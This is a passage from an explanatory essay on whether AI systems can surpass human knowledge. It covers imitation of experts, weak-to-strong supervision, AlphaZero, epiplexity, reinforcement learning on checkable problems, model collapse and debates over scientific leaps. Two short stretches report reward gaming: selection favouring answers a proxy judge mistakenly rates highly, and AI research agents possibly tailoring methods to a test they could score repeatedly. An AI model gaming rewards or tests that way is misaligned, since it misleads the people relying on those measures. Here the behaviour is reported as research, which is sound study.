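Skill denoising is the same voting effect as in the chess experiment. Each simulated expert got a random 20% of the facts right and had false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Four in five experts were wrong about any given fact, but they were wrong in different ways. If 20 people say that a singer was born in Lisbon and the other 80 name dozens of different cities, Lisbon is still the most common answer. At temperature 1, the model did only about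 as well as one expert.

In skill selection, a model learns more from people who know a subject because they write more about it. Imagine a lawyer who answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 10% of medical ones, and a doctor with the reverse record. On an exam with equal numbers of both, each gets 50%. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that simply imitates that text answers 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of legal questions correctly, and does equally well on medical ones. It outscores both people even at temperature 1. The theorem that a copy can't beat the best original doesn't apply, because it assumes that everyone contributes equally to the training text on every question.

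Abreu and colleagues tested selection with experts who knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew, the model's answers were nearly perfect. The more the experts wrote outside their specialities, the worse the model did. Plenty of people on the internet write about things they don't know well, and on a subject where the worst informed write the most, a model that imitates them will learn the wrong answers.

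Skill generalisation is the most interesting of the three because it can produce an answer that no expert had. Suppose one expert knows who composed a song and another knows where that composer was born. Neither can say where the song's composer was born, but a model that learned from both might. The researchers trained a model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples combining facts within one expert's field. They then tested it on combinations that crossed fields.

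The model got 34% right, when a simple guessing strategy would have got 20%. It had learned nearly all the separate facts, so it usually had both halves of the answer but failed to join them. Its score rose steadily with more examples of joined facts. Varying the wording of the separate facts raised the score to 37%, but varying the wording of the joined facts made no difference.

Letting the model write out the intermediate step helped far more, raising the score to over 60%. Once the model has written down the composer's name, it only has to give the composer's birthplace, which one of the experts knew. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation back into selection. It also suggests that written reasoning is so useful to language models because it can break an unanswered question into several that people have already answered.

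Diverse data helped in different ways. Denoising needed people who made different errors, selection needed people with different specialities, and generalisation needed many examples of how to combine facts. But in every case some expert already had each piece of the answer. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out what they call skill discovery.

### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

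Another reason to doubt that the writers' ability limits the model's is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that people confuse the two tasks. He gives the example of a list in which each line contains the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. A person can write such a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them. To predict the line from left to right, a model has to factor the product, which is far harder and, for large enough primes, beyond any known computer.

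Ordinary text contains similar problems. Researchers only have to report what happened in their experiment, but a model given only the methods section has to predict how the experiment will turn out. A writer may spend a day on a paragraph that the model has to predict one word at a time. Even mistakes can be hard to predict. Anyone can make up a nonsense word, but guessing it in advance would require knowing a great deal about the person who made it up. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human".

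*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) cites a 2022 comparison in which language models appeared to be much better than people at predicting the next word in a text. Bowman also points out that models read far more than any person could, which gives them more to remember and combine.

But a task can reward an ability without producing it. If an exam ends with an impossible question worth a thousand marks, students have a strong incentive to solve it but still won't. A model with limited computing power will mostly improve at whatever reduces its penalty with little computation, and factoring large numbers takes a lot. One reader commenting on the essay defends a more modest version of Yudkowsky's argument, that pretraining keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That is enough to refute the claim that human text must produce a human-level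 mind, but it doesn't show how far any actual model will get.

A good predictor's output can also understate its abilities. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play all of that person's mistakes. She may be much cleverer than her character, but the audience hears only the character. Similarly, a model that could perfectly predict a bad chess player would play bad chess when asked to continue that player's game. If pretraining does produce abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the training text, someone still has to get the model to use them.

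### Learning from a weaker teacher

People can't easily train a model to use an ability they don't have themselves, because they can't tell which of its answers are right. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI using a small model in place of people. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also separately trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

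They measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the small supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the same student gets 75% with the supervisor's labels and 90% with correct ones, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

The student outperformed its supervisor in nearly every test, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest student recovered about a quarter of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor. That rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, a student with a very weak supervisor recovered almost none of the gap, though passing the training through models of intermediate size helped. When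 the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

A model can learn to answer correctly even when many of its training labels are wrong. Suppose a beginner in French marks sentences as correct or incorrect and makes many mistakes. A native speaker who sees the marks can guess that the beginner was trying to judge grammar, and then do it properly. She already knows French, so the labels only have to show her what the task is. With too much training on the labels, though, the larger models also began to copy their supervisors' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, with the main limits coming from the quality of the supervisor and from fitting its labels too closely.

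Like the French speaker, the student had already learned from other people. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because the larger models had learned during pretraining how capable people do these tasks. They also suspect that future models will imitate human errors much better than these models imitated a small network's errors, which would make human errors harder to avoid. So the experiment shows a model outdoing its immediate teacher, but with a lot of help from what more capable people had written.

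Later work removed the teacher. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label a set of examples itself, starting from a few random labels. A search procedure then changed the labels so that the model could easily predict each one from all the others, while ruling out contradictions such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones in tests of mathematics and common misconceptions. It worked better than training on labels from paid workers in a test of judging which chatbot answers were more helpful and harmless.

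In one test, the model had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right 80% of the time, while five human annotators managed about 60%. Wen and colleagues call this superhuman, but someone who had studied writing styles for years might do better than those five. Still, the model had learned patterns the annotators hadn't noticed, drawn from a vast number of writers.

The method did no better than chance when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, because the model had no way to infer this private preference. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for both results. Nobody supplies labels at this stage, so the guidance comes from the pretrained model, and therefore from the text it learned from. The procedure makes the model's existing knowledge more consistent, but it can't add a fact that the model has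 no trace of.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two people spent a week tuning earlier methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. AI agents then searched for better methods and recovered 97%. However, the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time, so they may have tailored their methods to the test. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another method failed on programming. When the team tried one of the methods on a full-sized commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

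### What imitation leaves out

A model trained by imitation can outperform every one of its sources while doing very little thinking for itself. It can take a majority vote without thinking for itself in any of the four senses, and nothing in these experiments required it to direct itself or have its own goals.

Skill generalisation involves some originality, because the model gives a true answer that was not in its data. This could matter more than the toy example suggests. A million facts can form about half a trillion pairs, and no one has looked at more than a tiny fraction of the possible pairs in published knowledge. Most are useless, but a valuable discovery might only require connecting two papers whose authors never read each other's work. A model that was good at finding such connections could outperform any individual scientist at this task, even if it was trained only on human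 text.

Imitation is weakest at independent judgement. A model can reject one person's mistake because other people got it right, but a mistake that nearly everyone makes looks just like the truth in its training data. In principle, a model could detect that a common belief contradicts other things people have written and identify which is wrong. None of these experiments tests whether models can do this, and lowering the temperature makes the unpopular answer less likely. A model can more easily learn that the majority is wrong about a chess move if it is trained on the results of games where that move is played.

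## How far can a system get by its own trial and error?

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested how much a program could learn from results alone. It built one that taught itself a game without seeing any human moves.

### Learning from games against itself

In the game of Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after learning largely from millions of moves by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the paper that introduced it, reports that AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier program 100 games to 0. Its training took about three days and 4.9 million games, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college.

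DeepMind then generalised the method into AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's adjustable numbers start out random, so both outputs are worthless at first.

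Before each move, the program explores ways the game might continue. It favours moves the network rates highly and that have led to promising positions, but also moves it has rarely tried. The number of times it explored each move is usually a better guide than the network's initial rating, because it reflects what happens several moves later. The program uses these counts to choose moves for both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.

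A training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce this penalty:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *z* is the actual result and *v* is the forecast. If the network forecast 0.6 for a side that went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, while a forecast of −0.6 would have made it only 0.16. The second term compares the network's move probabilities *p* with the share *π* of the search that each move received. This is much like the penalty in pretraining, except that the network has to predict those shares instead of what a person wrote. The last term, where *θ* stands for all the adjustable numbers and *c* is a constant, keeps those numbers from growing too large.

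Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move wins a knight and spends 70% of its effort there. After training, the network will give such moves a high probability before any search, so the next search can start from better estimates and look further ahead. That search then produces better training data for the network. The process can start from random play because the opponent is always exactly as strong as the player. Even when both sides move at random, one sometimes wins, and the winner's moves were on average slightly better.

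AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. After nine hours, it played 1,000 games against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer chess championship, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. It beat Stockfish with far less search, examining about 60,000 chess positions per second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

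AlphaZero rediscovered the common human chess openings. In shogi, it often played one of the two most popular openings but rarely the other, which it departed from on the first move. The shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu remarks in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), that some of its moves, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board, went against shogi theory and looked dangerous, yet it stayed in control. This resembles independent judgement, although AlphaZero had learned shogi without being taught that theory.

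Some of what AlphaZero learned is also useful to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero's network and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters using example positions. All four got better at solving such positions. The sample was small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice on one type of puzzle. Still, if grandmasters can learn from a program that never learned from them, it found something their training had missed. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

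### What people still supplied

"Without human knowledge" is a fair description of the training data, but people supplied the rules, defined winning, and designed the network, the search and the training procedure. The program could explore possible continuations only because the rules specified exactly which position each move would produce. AlphaGo Zero's designers also built in the fact that a Go position is essentially unchanged when someone rotates or reflects the board. AlphaZero had to do without this help, because the symmetry doesn't hold for chess.

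AlphaZero also needed a lot of computing power, although David Silver, who led the work, told Agence France-Presse that "algorithms matter much more" than data and computing power, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. The system generated its practice games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. One such chip would have needed about five years to produce the chess games and about 178 years to produce the Go games.

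The result was also narrow. DeepMind used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning, points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. AlphaZero was original and superhuman at three games, but it didn't choose the games or define what counted as winning.

### Getting more out than went in

AlphaZero started with the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and produced a network that takes up megabytes and plays better than anyone alive, yet standard information theory implies that it learned almost nothing.

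In Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, an event of probability *P* carries log₂(1/*P*) bits of information. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and an event that was certain to happen carries none. A fixed procedure therefore can't add information, because anyone who knows the procedure and its input could predict the output with certainty. Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, leads to nearly the same conclusion. By this measure, AlphaZero's network is barely more complex than the short program that produced it, which consists of the training program, the rules of the game and any random numbers used.

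In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) blame both theories' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. A solved sudoku contains no information that wasn't in the clues, yet people look up the solution at the back of the book. Someone with limited time can learn something by working out what follows from what they already know.

They propose a measure that takes account of this limit. Imagine a program that assigns a probability to every possible version of some data, and that has to do so within a time limit *T*. Among all such programs, choose the one, *P*\*, that makes this total as small as possible:

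length of the program + expected value of log₂(1/*P*(data))

The second part is the information still needed to specify the data, given the program's predictions. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the winning program the data's *epiplexity*, and the second part its time-bounded entropy. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have little of either, because a tiny program predicts them perfectly. A million coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than chance. Records of chess games contain many regularities, so a much longer program can predict the moves well enough to reduce the second part by more than its own extra length.

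Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the difference with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that can each be on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight on-or-off choices specify a rule. The team trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps.

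With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly and had little left to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they couldn't distinguish the results from randomness. With rule 54, they improved slowly and steadily as they picked up more structure. The rules were equally short, and the computer applied each one the same number of times. So the length of a computation's instructions doesn't determine how much there is to learn from it.

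A system with less computing power may even need to know more. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model that can't calculate all 48 steps can still make good predictions by learning how these patterns behave. When Finzi and colleagues let models write out the intermediate rows, those with enough computing power suddenly did much better, and the epiplexity fell. They had probably learned the simple rule and started applying it step by step. Similarly, a chess player who could examine every possible game wouldn't need advice about controlling the centre.

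Even the order of the data can matter. In another experiment, the team trained models on the same chess games in two different orders. Some models saw the moves and then the final position, while others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second task was harder, and the team estimated that the models extracted more structure from it. Those models were later better at judging which side was ahead.

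This undermines the argument that a model trained to imitate people can't surpass them. Finzi and colleagues reject that argument because a model with limited computing power may have to learn things the process that generated its data never used. But they prove less than AlphaZero seems to require. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. That guaranteed minimum rises by only a roughly constant amount each time the length doubles. They also warn that learning a lot of structure may not help with a given task.

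Some questions can't be answered without new evidence, and epiplexity doesn't change that. If someone tosses a coin in a locked room, a computer outside can't work out how it landed, however powerful it is, because nothing it has received depends on the answer. The rules of Go determine which moves win, so a computer can find those moves from the rules alone, but nobody has a complete set of rules for how a new drug affects the liver. Computation can still draw out unnoticed consequences of the evidence we have, and there may be a great many.

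### Marking a language model's answers

Mathematics and programming are closer to Go than to medicine, because a program can often check the answer. Many expected reinforcement learning on such problems to work as it had for AlphaZero, with language models discovering new ways to reason.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it had not done so. They compared trained models with the models from which the training had started, which for the mathematics tests were base models. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is:

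1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the probability that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%. So it succeeds at least once about 92% of the time.

The ranking of two models can therefore reverse as the number of attempts grows. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem in an exam would score 1% with one attempt per problem and 92% with 256. A model that always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the others would score 60% either way. Most people would rather use the second model, but the first can solve more of the problems if it has enough attempts.

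Yue and colleagues found something like this in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, and tested it on competition problems not used in that training.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
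| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training by trial and error nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve given enough attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts, while the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at reasoning it could already do but doesn't teach it any new reasoning. By contrast, a small model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions could solve a wider range of problems than before.

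Their results are more mixed than their conclusion suggests. They also compared six training algorithms, using two sets of problems the models hadn't trained on. On the easier set, all six trained models were still very slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. On the harder set, three were ahead and three were behind. None of these gaps was larger than about two percentage points, so the base model had roughly caught up with the trained ones by 256 attempts.

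A likely explanation is the way the model gets feedback. AlphaZero plays an opponent of its own strength, so it always has some chance of winning, but a language model faces a fixed problem, and if all its attempts fail, there is no success to reinforce. Yue and colleagues had the model make eight attempts at each problem per round of training. At that rate, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem will almost never produce a correct solution to learn from. They add that there are vastly more possible texts than possible Go moves, so the model has to rely on what pretraining has made likely. This keeps its attempts sensible, but also close to what it already tends to produce.

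### Does the ceiling hold?

One objection is that a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. On the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 out of 6 and the trained model for 4 out of 6. Programming problems are hard to pass by luck because a program must pass every test, and the results there followed the same pattern.

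Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made the check systematic by counting an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems however many attempts each was given. That suggests that many of the correct answers the base model reached only after many attempts were lucky, but the result depends on how well the judge can spot bad reasoning.

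Another objection is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia addressed this by training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They also took measures to stop its answers from becoming too uniform. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training could take a model beyond its base, and *ProRL* is evidence that it sometimes can. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title, and proposes to get beyond the base model with a curriculum, a chosen order for the training problems.

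The models in Yue and colleagues' main experiments had at most 32 billion adjustable numbers and answered each problem in one go. Today's leading systems are much more capable, and many work as agents that can try something, see what happens and try again. Yue and colleagues suggested that this kind of interaction might remove the limit they found.

The distinction between "more reliable" and "new" may also matter less than it seems. Suppose a proof needs ten steps in a row, and a model has a 1% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the chance to 60% per step, it will succeed about once in 165 attempts. Training has then made the proof achievable in practice, even though the model could already get each step right occasionally. In principle even a program that types at random would eventually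 write the proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so what a system can find always depends on how many attempts it can make. AlphaZero's training, too, only made good moves more likely, since it could have played any of them by chance before training began.

That argument holds only if the base model can already produce every step. If one step in ten requires an idea that the base model has practically no chance of producing, practicing the other nine won't help.

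### Setting its own exercises

In all these experiments, people chose the problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which a language model makes up its own. The model writes a short computer program and an input for it. The system runs the program to check that it works, is safe and gives the same output every time, which produces an exercise with a known answer. The model must then predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

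The model gets rewards for solving exercises and for setting good ones. It gets no reward for setting an exercise that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward for setting an exercise is higher the less often the model solves it, so an exercise solved a quarter of the time earns 0.75. This encourages the model to work at the edge of its ability, whereas AlphaZero stayed there automatically because its opponent was evenly matched. On tests of mathematics and programming, the resulting model did better overall than comparable models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems written by people.

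Despite its name, *Absolute Zero* begins with a model already pretrained on a great deal of human text. The system has some self-direction because it chooses what to practise, but people set the purpose of the practice. They wrote the formula for a good exercise, and the exercises all concern short programs because a computer can check those. A system trained this way may become very good at the kinds of problem it can generate and check.

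In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI is running out of useful human data and that imitation won't take it far beyond human knowledge. They expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from the world rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit could learn from their heart rate and sleep, and a scientific agent from the results of experiments.

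This would get round the problem of the locked room, because experience brings new evidence. It would also be slow. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games per second in training. A laboratory that ran one experiment per day would need more than 13,000 years to collect as many results as AlphaGo Zero got from its training games. Simulations are faster, but they are only as good as the theory that people put into them. Perhaps an agent that already knew most of what people have written would need far fewer experiments than AlphaGo Zero needed games. Silver and Sutton's essay is a forecast and a research programme, and it doesn't settle how many experiments would be enough.

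### When nothing marks the answers

Many things people want from a superhuman machine can't be checked automatically. No program can determine whether an essay is wise, and the effects of a policy may take decades to appear. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions in place of an automatic check.

This works up to a point. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured where it stops working in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed a standard of quality they could check as often as they liked, so they used one large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its judgments. As they selected answers more strongly for a smaller model's approval, quality as rated by the large model first rose and then fell, because the selection had begun to favor answers that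 the smaller model mistakenly rated highly. Chess programs don't face this problem when they learn from the results of their games, because the rules determine exactly what counts as checkmate.

A model can train on its own output without any judge, but its errors may then build up. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text produced by the one before it. Each generation was worse than the last. In one example, a passage about church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours by the ninth generation.

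When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose that one text in a hundred mentions some unusual fact, and that a model writes 100 texts for its successor to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of them will mention the fact, and if none does, no later generation can recover it. Lowering the temperature, which helped models outplay the amateurs they had learned from, would speed up this loss by making unusual answers even rarer.

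However, the experiment was harsher than what developers would normally do, because each generation's text replaced the original. In Shumailov and colleagues' tests, keeping a tenth of the original text made the damage much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when new text is added to the old instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data makes the average error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its original value. The paper's experiments with language models also showed no collapse when data accumulated.

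So a developer can avoid collapse by keeping old data, but this doesn't make the model improve. AlphaZero became superhuman by training only on games it played against itself, because the rules determined which side had won each one. A model that practises philosophy by reading its own essays has no comparable test of whether they are right. It may become more consistent and fluent, and may even find some of its own contradictions, but this practice won't reveal a mistake it started with if that mistake fits well with everything else it has read.

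## Does discovery take a leap that learning from data cannot make?

Some of the greatest advances in science began when someone rejected an assumption that fitted almost everything else people knew. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that the structure of large language models (LLMs) makes them incapable of such advances. He works at Google DeepMind and contributed to AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, so he knows what AI systems can do.

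### Three kinds of inference

Zahavy's framework comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who sorted inferences by how they combine a rule, a case and a result. In his example, the rule is that all the beans in a certain bag are white, the case is that these beans came from the bag, and the result is that these beans are white.

Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result, and its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Induction goes from cases and results to the rule. If you take many handfuls from a bag of beans and every bean is white, you conclude that all the beans in the bag are white. Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case. You find white beans on the table, you know that the bag holds only white beans, and you guess that the beans on the table came from the bag. The guess may be wrong, but it would explain what you found.

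Zahavy also uses "abduction" to mean inventing a new rule to explain a surprising result. His argument depends on this second meaning, because guessing which bag the beans came from is much easier than thinking of a bag when nobody has ever seen one. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but denies that they can invent a cause nobody has yet put into words.

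Models haven't always done well even at the easier kind of abduction. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models did worse at abduction than at deduction on short logical problems with three possible answers. The researchers would expect people to do better at abduction than at deduction, since abduction is the more everyday kind of inference.

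### Einstein's missing error signal

Zahavy's case study is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Isaac Newton had described gravity as a force that acts at a distance. In Einstein's theory, matter curves space and time, and falling objects follow the straightest possible paths. Zahavy asks whether a system that learned from the data of Einstein's day would have had any reason to look for such a theory.

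A neural network learns by reducing the error in its predictions, but Newton's theory of gravity left almost no error to reduce. The only known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly faster than the theory predicted. Astronomers suspected that an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, was the cause. A system that minimised error might also have added a planet and kept Newton's account of space and time.

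Proposing a hidden planet to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit would have been sensible. Urbain Le Verrier had used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict where Neptune would be, and astronomers found it there in 1846. He later proposed a hidden planet to explain Mercury's orbit too. The two anomalies looked much alike, and astronomers could not tell from the measurements that an unseen planet explained the first while the second required a new geometry of space and time.

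Zahavy uses this history to argue against the view that scientific discovery is a form of data compression, the search for a short description that accounts for many observations. Someone could reply that Einstein was compressing theories, since he explained inertia and gravity together. Zahavy answers that the simplicity became visible only afterwards. While Einstein was developing the theory, it grew more complicated, with curved geometry and ten equations in place of Newton's one.

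But an inconsistency between theories can be an error signal too, just as a wrong prediction can. Zahavy himself writes that Einstein was troubled by an inconsistency between Newton's action at a distance and the newer physics of electromagnetic fields. Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity had made the conflict worse by ruling out any influence that travels faster than light. The physicist Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, likewise argues that Einstein's insights came from asking that our account of nature be coherent. People could detect this conflict by comparing the theories, and others besides Einstein did. Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström also published new theories of gravity in 1912 and 1913.

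Zahavy accepts that a current AI system could plausibly flag such a contradiction, much as it finds a bug in a program, but replies that finding a fault isn't the same as knowing how to fix it. That is true, but it narrows his argument considerably. A system trained on the physics of 1907 could have had a reason to look for a new theory of gravity, even if its data didn't show which one to adopt.

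### How much of it was deduction?

Zahavy also concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions Einstein held in 1915. Einstein assumed, among other things, that the laws of physics apply equally to all observers, including accelerating ones, that gravity's own energy produces more gravity, and that the new theory must agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and objects move slowly.

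This concession covers most of the work that led to general relativity. By 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, had nearly found the right equations, but they rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations disagreed with Newton's law in the simplest cases. The mistake was in an assumption about unchanging gravitational fields, and it delayed Einstein by two years. Zahavy thinks a current system could in theory find such a mistake by dropping each assumption in turn and working out what followed.

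Data played a part at this stage too. Einstein had started without an error signal from observations, but by the summer of 1915 he had one, because he knew that his faulty theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. That November he showed that his evolving equations gave the right orbit.

Zahavy's concession is a judgement about plausibility, not an experimental result. Current models were trained on texts about general relativity, so testing them can't show whether they would have derived it without those texts. An experiment with a model trained only on texts that predate the theory might show this.

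The main thing left for a leap to explain is the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. In 1907 it occurred to Einstein that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at once, exactly as if they had fallen. Physicists already knew that all objects fall at the same rate, and experiments had confirmed the underlying equality of gravitational and inertial mass to about one part in a billion. Einstein took this as a clue to what gravity is.

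### Does a leap need a body?

Zahavy thinks that Einstein could take this step because he knew what weight feels like, whereas a language model is trained only on descriptions of it. He proposes using a world model, a system that simulates an environment in which an agent can act. A video generator may show an apple falling only because unsupported things usually fall in its training clips. In a simulation that responds to actions, such as DeepMind's Genie, an agent could simulate cutting the elevator cable and observe what happens.

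This probably wouldn't have produced the equivalence principle. A simulation based on Newton's laws already shows objects floating inside a falling elevator, because they and the elevator accelerate at the same rate. The scene looks the same whether that equal acceleration is a coincidence or a basic fact about gravity. An agent could use the simulation to explore an idea, but it would still have to decide which facts to build a theory on.

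Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give an example of a leap that needed no bodily imagination. In 1900 the physicist Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in packets of size *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the radiation's frequency and *h* is a constant. Balani and Panda say that he proposed this because classical physics implied that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. They also say that no data pointed to his answer.

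The history only partly supports their argument. In 1900, new measurements contradicted the radiation formula Planck had been defending. He found another formula that fitted them, and only then looked for a derivation, which led him to the packets. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) similarly class Planck's early formula with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, as equations that fitted data before anyone had the principles to explain them. Planck is therefore a good example of a leap that didn't depend on having a body, but he did have an error signal, because the measurements disagreed with his earlier formula.

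Balani and Panda argue that being wrong has no physical consequence for a model whose adjustable numbers stay fixed while it answers, so nothing forces it to revise a rule. That may be true of a model answering a single question, but it is less convincing for reinforcement learning, where failure changes the model, or for an agent that has to keep working until its program passes a test.

They also report Zheng-Xin's reply to Zahavy that there is more than one route to general relativity. The physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same equations by assuming that a certain kind of massless particle carries gravity, and most of his remaining steps were deductions. Feynman already knew which theory he was trying to reach, and he used quantum theory that didn't exist in 1907. Still, his route shows that one path to a discovery may require a leap where another requires mostly calculation.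 If a machine can calculate far more than we can, it could take paths that would be hopeless for us.

Some leaps may also consist of noticing that two things are the same. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, calls this identity abduction and suggests that a change of representation, such as a new diagram, can reveal the match without physical experience. Balani and Panda note that the equivalence principle may be an example. Farmer proposes a system that would search for such matches and then try to refute them, but doesn't claim that current models have this ability in general.

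### A leap in miniature

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tested whether models can abandon an answer they would normally give. It used mathematical puzzles that hide part of a structure, where a standard construction called a Kan extension gives the default way to fill in the missing part.

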